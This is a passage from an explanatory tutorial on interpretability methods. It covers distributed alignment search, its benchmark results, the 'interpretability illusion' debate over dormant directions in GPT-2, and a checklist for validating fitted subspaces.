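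DAS is not always the best method. At the best layer for the answer letter, swapping the whole activation works every time, while DAS works 94% of the time. By that layer, the activation presumably holds little else that affects the answer, so there is little to separate. For the carried digit, Mueller and colleagues regard every Gemma result as chance. Gemma splits numbers into single digits and may not have a carried-digit variable. In Llama-3.1-8B, which reads a multi-digit number as one token, DAS reached 54 (65), ahead of raw coordinates at 47 (58). In GPT-2, on the sentences with two names, DAS and masked raw coordinates were almost tied for name order, with squared errors of 2.20 and 2.22.

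On the RAVEL tasks in Gemma, DAS scored 9 points higher than the masked raw coordinates for a city's continent, 4 points higher for its country and 8 points higher for its language. Swapping the whole activation did poorly because it changes all three attributes together.

A shared task later in 2025 invited other researchers to improve on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team entered this part, with two nonlinear extensions of DAS. One passes the rotated coordinates through a tanh function, and the other also trains a small neural network to mix them. In Llama, the tanh version raised average swap accuracy from 75 to 84 for continent, from 58 to 70 for country and from 63 to 72 for language. The larger version scored almost the same. On the carried digit, which had been the hardest variable to find, the tanh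 version scored 53 and DAS scored 54.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, take a different approach, which fits the directions without any supervision. They divide the activation space into thousands of regions and describe each one by a centre and 10 directions of local variation. An activation in region j then has the form

x = μⱼ + Wⱼz + noise,

where μⱼ is the centre, Wⱼ holds the local directions and z holds the scores. This resembles a separate PCA in each region, and it can represent concepts that do not lie along one direction of the whole space. In their tests, the method outperformed masking on five of eight tasks. They describe it as often competitive with DAS, which is a weaker claim than beating it, but still a strong result for directions fitted without targets.

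### How an unused direction can pass the test

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can have exactly the intended effect along a direction the model does not normally use. Two coordinates are enough to see how. Let the first coordinate track the label without affecting the output, and let the second coordinate determine the output but always equal zero. Inputs of one class have the activation (1, 0) and those of the other (−1, 0), and the output is zero for both. The table shows what happens when a researcher swaps from (1, 0) into (−1, 0):

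| direction | edited activation | output |
|---|---|---|
| first coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |

Only the swap along (1, 1) changes the output. The two inputs' scores differ because their first coordinates differ, and the swap adds half of that difference to the second coordinate. Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate causally disconnected. They call the second dormant because it can affect the output but does not vary on real inputs.

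Training by intervention favours this mixture. Take a unit vector at an angle θ to the first axis. The difference in scores is 2 cos θ, and a fraction sin θ of it goes into the second coordinate. The output therefore changes by

2 cos θ sin θ = sin 2θ,

which is largest at 45 degrees. If the training target is an output that follows the label, gradient descent will find (1, 1), although the model's ordinary output does not depend on the label at all.

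The problem arises because an orthogonal swap reads and writes along the same direction. An oblique swap can avoid it by writing the difference along the pattern of the score, which is (1, 0) here because only the first coordinate varies. The edited activation is then (1, 0), and the output stays at zero. Ablation and keep-only edits have the same weakness. Removing (1, 1) from (−1, 0) gives (−0.5, 0.5), and keeping only (1, 1) gives (−0.5, −0.5), so both edits change the output.

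### The name-order direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the task of completing a sentence with whichever of two names occurs only once. Earlier research had shown that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which name came first, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the correct name.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to fit one direction for name order in each of two places between these groups of heads: the hidden layer of the MLP in layer 8 (a small network that processes each token separately) and the residual stream after layer 8. The earlier research had found no important role for this MLP. It has 3,072 hidden coordinates but writes only 768 numbers back to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 hidden directions have no effect on its output.

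They then split each fitted direction into a part that later computation reads and a part it does not. In the residual stream, every direction is read by at least one later component, so they counted only what three of the name-copying heads read. Each table cell gives the share of the model's preference for the correct name that a swap removed, followed by the share of answers that changed to the other name. If the first share is above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average after the swap.

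| part swapped | MLP hidden layer | residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| whole activation | −8% / 0.0% | 124% / 54.8% |
| DAS direction | 47% / 4.2% | 141% / 74.8% |
| read part only | 14% / 0.2% | 128% / 63.1% |
| unread part only | 0% / 0.0% | 14% / 0.4% |

In the MLP, swapping the activation along the fitted direction removes almost half of the preference, but swapping the whole activation slightly strengthens it. Most of the effect disappears without the unread part of the direction, although that part has no effect on its own. This is the same combination as in the two-coordinate case. In the residual stream, the read part alone works almost as well as the full direction.

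Overfitting is unlikely to explain the MLP result, because Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on sentences with new names, objects and templates. The effect also appeared with 100 directions instead of one. Even after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with a stronger effect than the original.

They found similar directions for facts in GPT-2 XL. For example, swapping along one of them made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. Again, the effect disappeared when they removed the unread part or swapped the whole MLP activation. They showed that swapping along such a direction is closely related to editing a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to the MLP's weights. This may explain why earlier researchers could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

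### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see such directions as real facts about the network rather than illusions, and argue that removing the unread part is a poor test because even a faithful direction can have a large unread part. Earlier layers determine the directions in which activations vary with the input, and there is no reason to expect these to exclude directions that later layers ignore.

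Wu and colleagues use a toy network from the original paper as their example. For an input x, its hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues treat the third coordinate as the faithful direction and (1, 1, 0) as the illusory one. Swapping along either transfers the source's output exactly. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping along the third coordinate gives an output of 5, while swapping along its read part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives only 1.8. The test would therefore reject the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful.

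This arithmetic depends on leaving the read part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to unit length, as Makelov and colleagues do, restores the output to 5, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the loss even larger. This happens because the rescaled read part points along the network's output weights, (0, 2, 1), and swapping along them copies the whole output. The illusory direction (1, 1, 0) has a read part that points the same way, so it also passes the rescaled test. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6 and looks better than the faithful one. Neither version of the test can distinguish the two directions in this network, so the main point of the reply holds.

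In the toy network, whether a direction is faithful or illusory depends partly on the choice of coordinates. Makelov and colleagues note that a rotation of the hidden layer swaps the roles of the two directions. They argue that this does not carry over to GPT-2, where the rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the MLP direction was never a success. It changed only 4.2% of answers, although GPT-2 performs the task correctly 91.6% of the time. In their own study of how Alpaca solves a simple reasoning task, swap accuracy was around 85% even on unfamiliar kinds of input, so they would read 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already defended the log-probability measure, arguing that several components usually contribute to one answer, so a component that removes almost half of the preference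 is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

A strict threshold on swap accuracy would have excluded the MLP direction but not the toy direction (1, 1, 0), which succeeds every time. The two groups also answer somewhat different questions. Swapping along the MLP direction shows how GPT-2 would respond to an activation that ordinary inputs do not produce. Swapping the whole MLP activation did not weaken GPT-2's preference, and this result is more relevant to what the model does on ordinary sentences. The result with random weights also makes it doubtful that GPT-2 learned the direction.

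### Nonlinear maps

DAS limits the search to rotations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general version, in which any learnable, invertible map can translate activations into separate variables. The nonlinear entries in the shared task similarly relax this restriction. Arad and colleagues warn that such maps are very expressive. They cite *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that nonlinear maps can potentially locate any feature, including ones absent from the model.

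A sufficiently flexible map can make a swap succeed even if the model never computes the hypothesised variable. Suppose that every input has its own activation. The map can give each activation a code, with the variable in one coordinate and everything else in the others. After a swap, the code combines parts of two inputs, and often no real input has that combination. The map can then decode it to any activation that makes the model produce the target. A rotation has much less freedom, because it uses the same k directions to read a score and to write it back.

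Testing on held-out pairs detects a map that has memorised its training data, but not one that has learned to compute the variable itself. For example, if the activations represent two objects, a nonlinear map can compare them and store the result in a separate coordinate. Nonlinear probes have the same problem. The gains on RAVEL may still reflect real structure in Llama, especially since the simple tanh version did as well as the larger one, but Arad and colleagues call for further controls before anyone draws that conclusion.

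### Checks for a fitted subspace

Each of these checks tests a different explanation for a successful swap:

1. Measure swap accuracy on pairs with new words and templates. Choosing k directions among d coordinates involves k(d − k) free parameters, or about 400,000 for 100 directions in 4,096 dimensions. Makelov and colleagues found that DAS overfits when the training sentences contain only a few names.
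2. Swap the whole activation at the same place. If this has no effect but the fitted direction has a large one, the direction probably works through a dormant pathway.
3. If the weights that read the activation are known, remove the unread part, rescale the rest to unit length and swap again. A large drop is a reason for suspicion, but the toy network shows that neither outcome is conclusive.
4. Swap obliquely, reading with the fitted directions and writing along their patterns. This keeps the edit within the directions in which real activations vary. It also transfers anything else that correlates with the scores, so it works best when the attributes vary independently across inputs.
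5. Repeat the fit on a copy of the layer with random weights, and again with the variable's values shuffled. If swap accuracy stays high, the search is creating the effect.
6. Fit rival variables, including the raw inputs from which the hypothesised variable would be computed, and search for them inside the fitted subspace. In BERT, this check revealed the two words behind the apparent relation.
7. Include pairs for which the output should stay the same. A subspace that overwrites other attributes will fail on these.
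8. Look for evidence that does not come from the swap. For the residual-stream direction in GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues computed the direction that most strongly shifts the attention of the name-copying heads. Its cosine with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They also confirmed that the heads known to signal name order write to the DAS direction.
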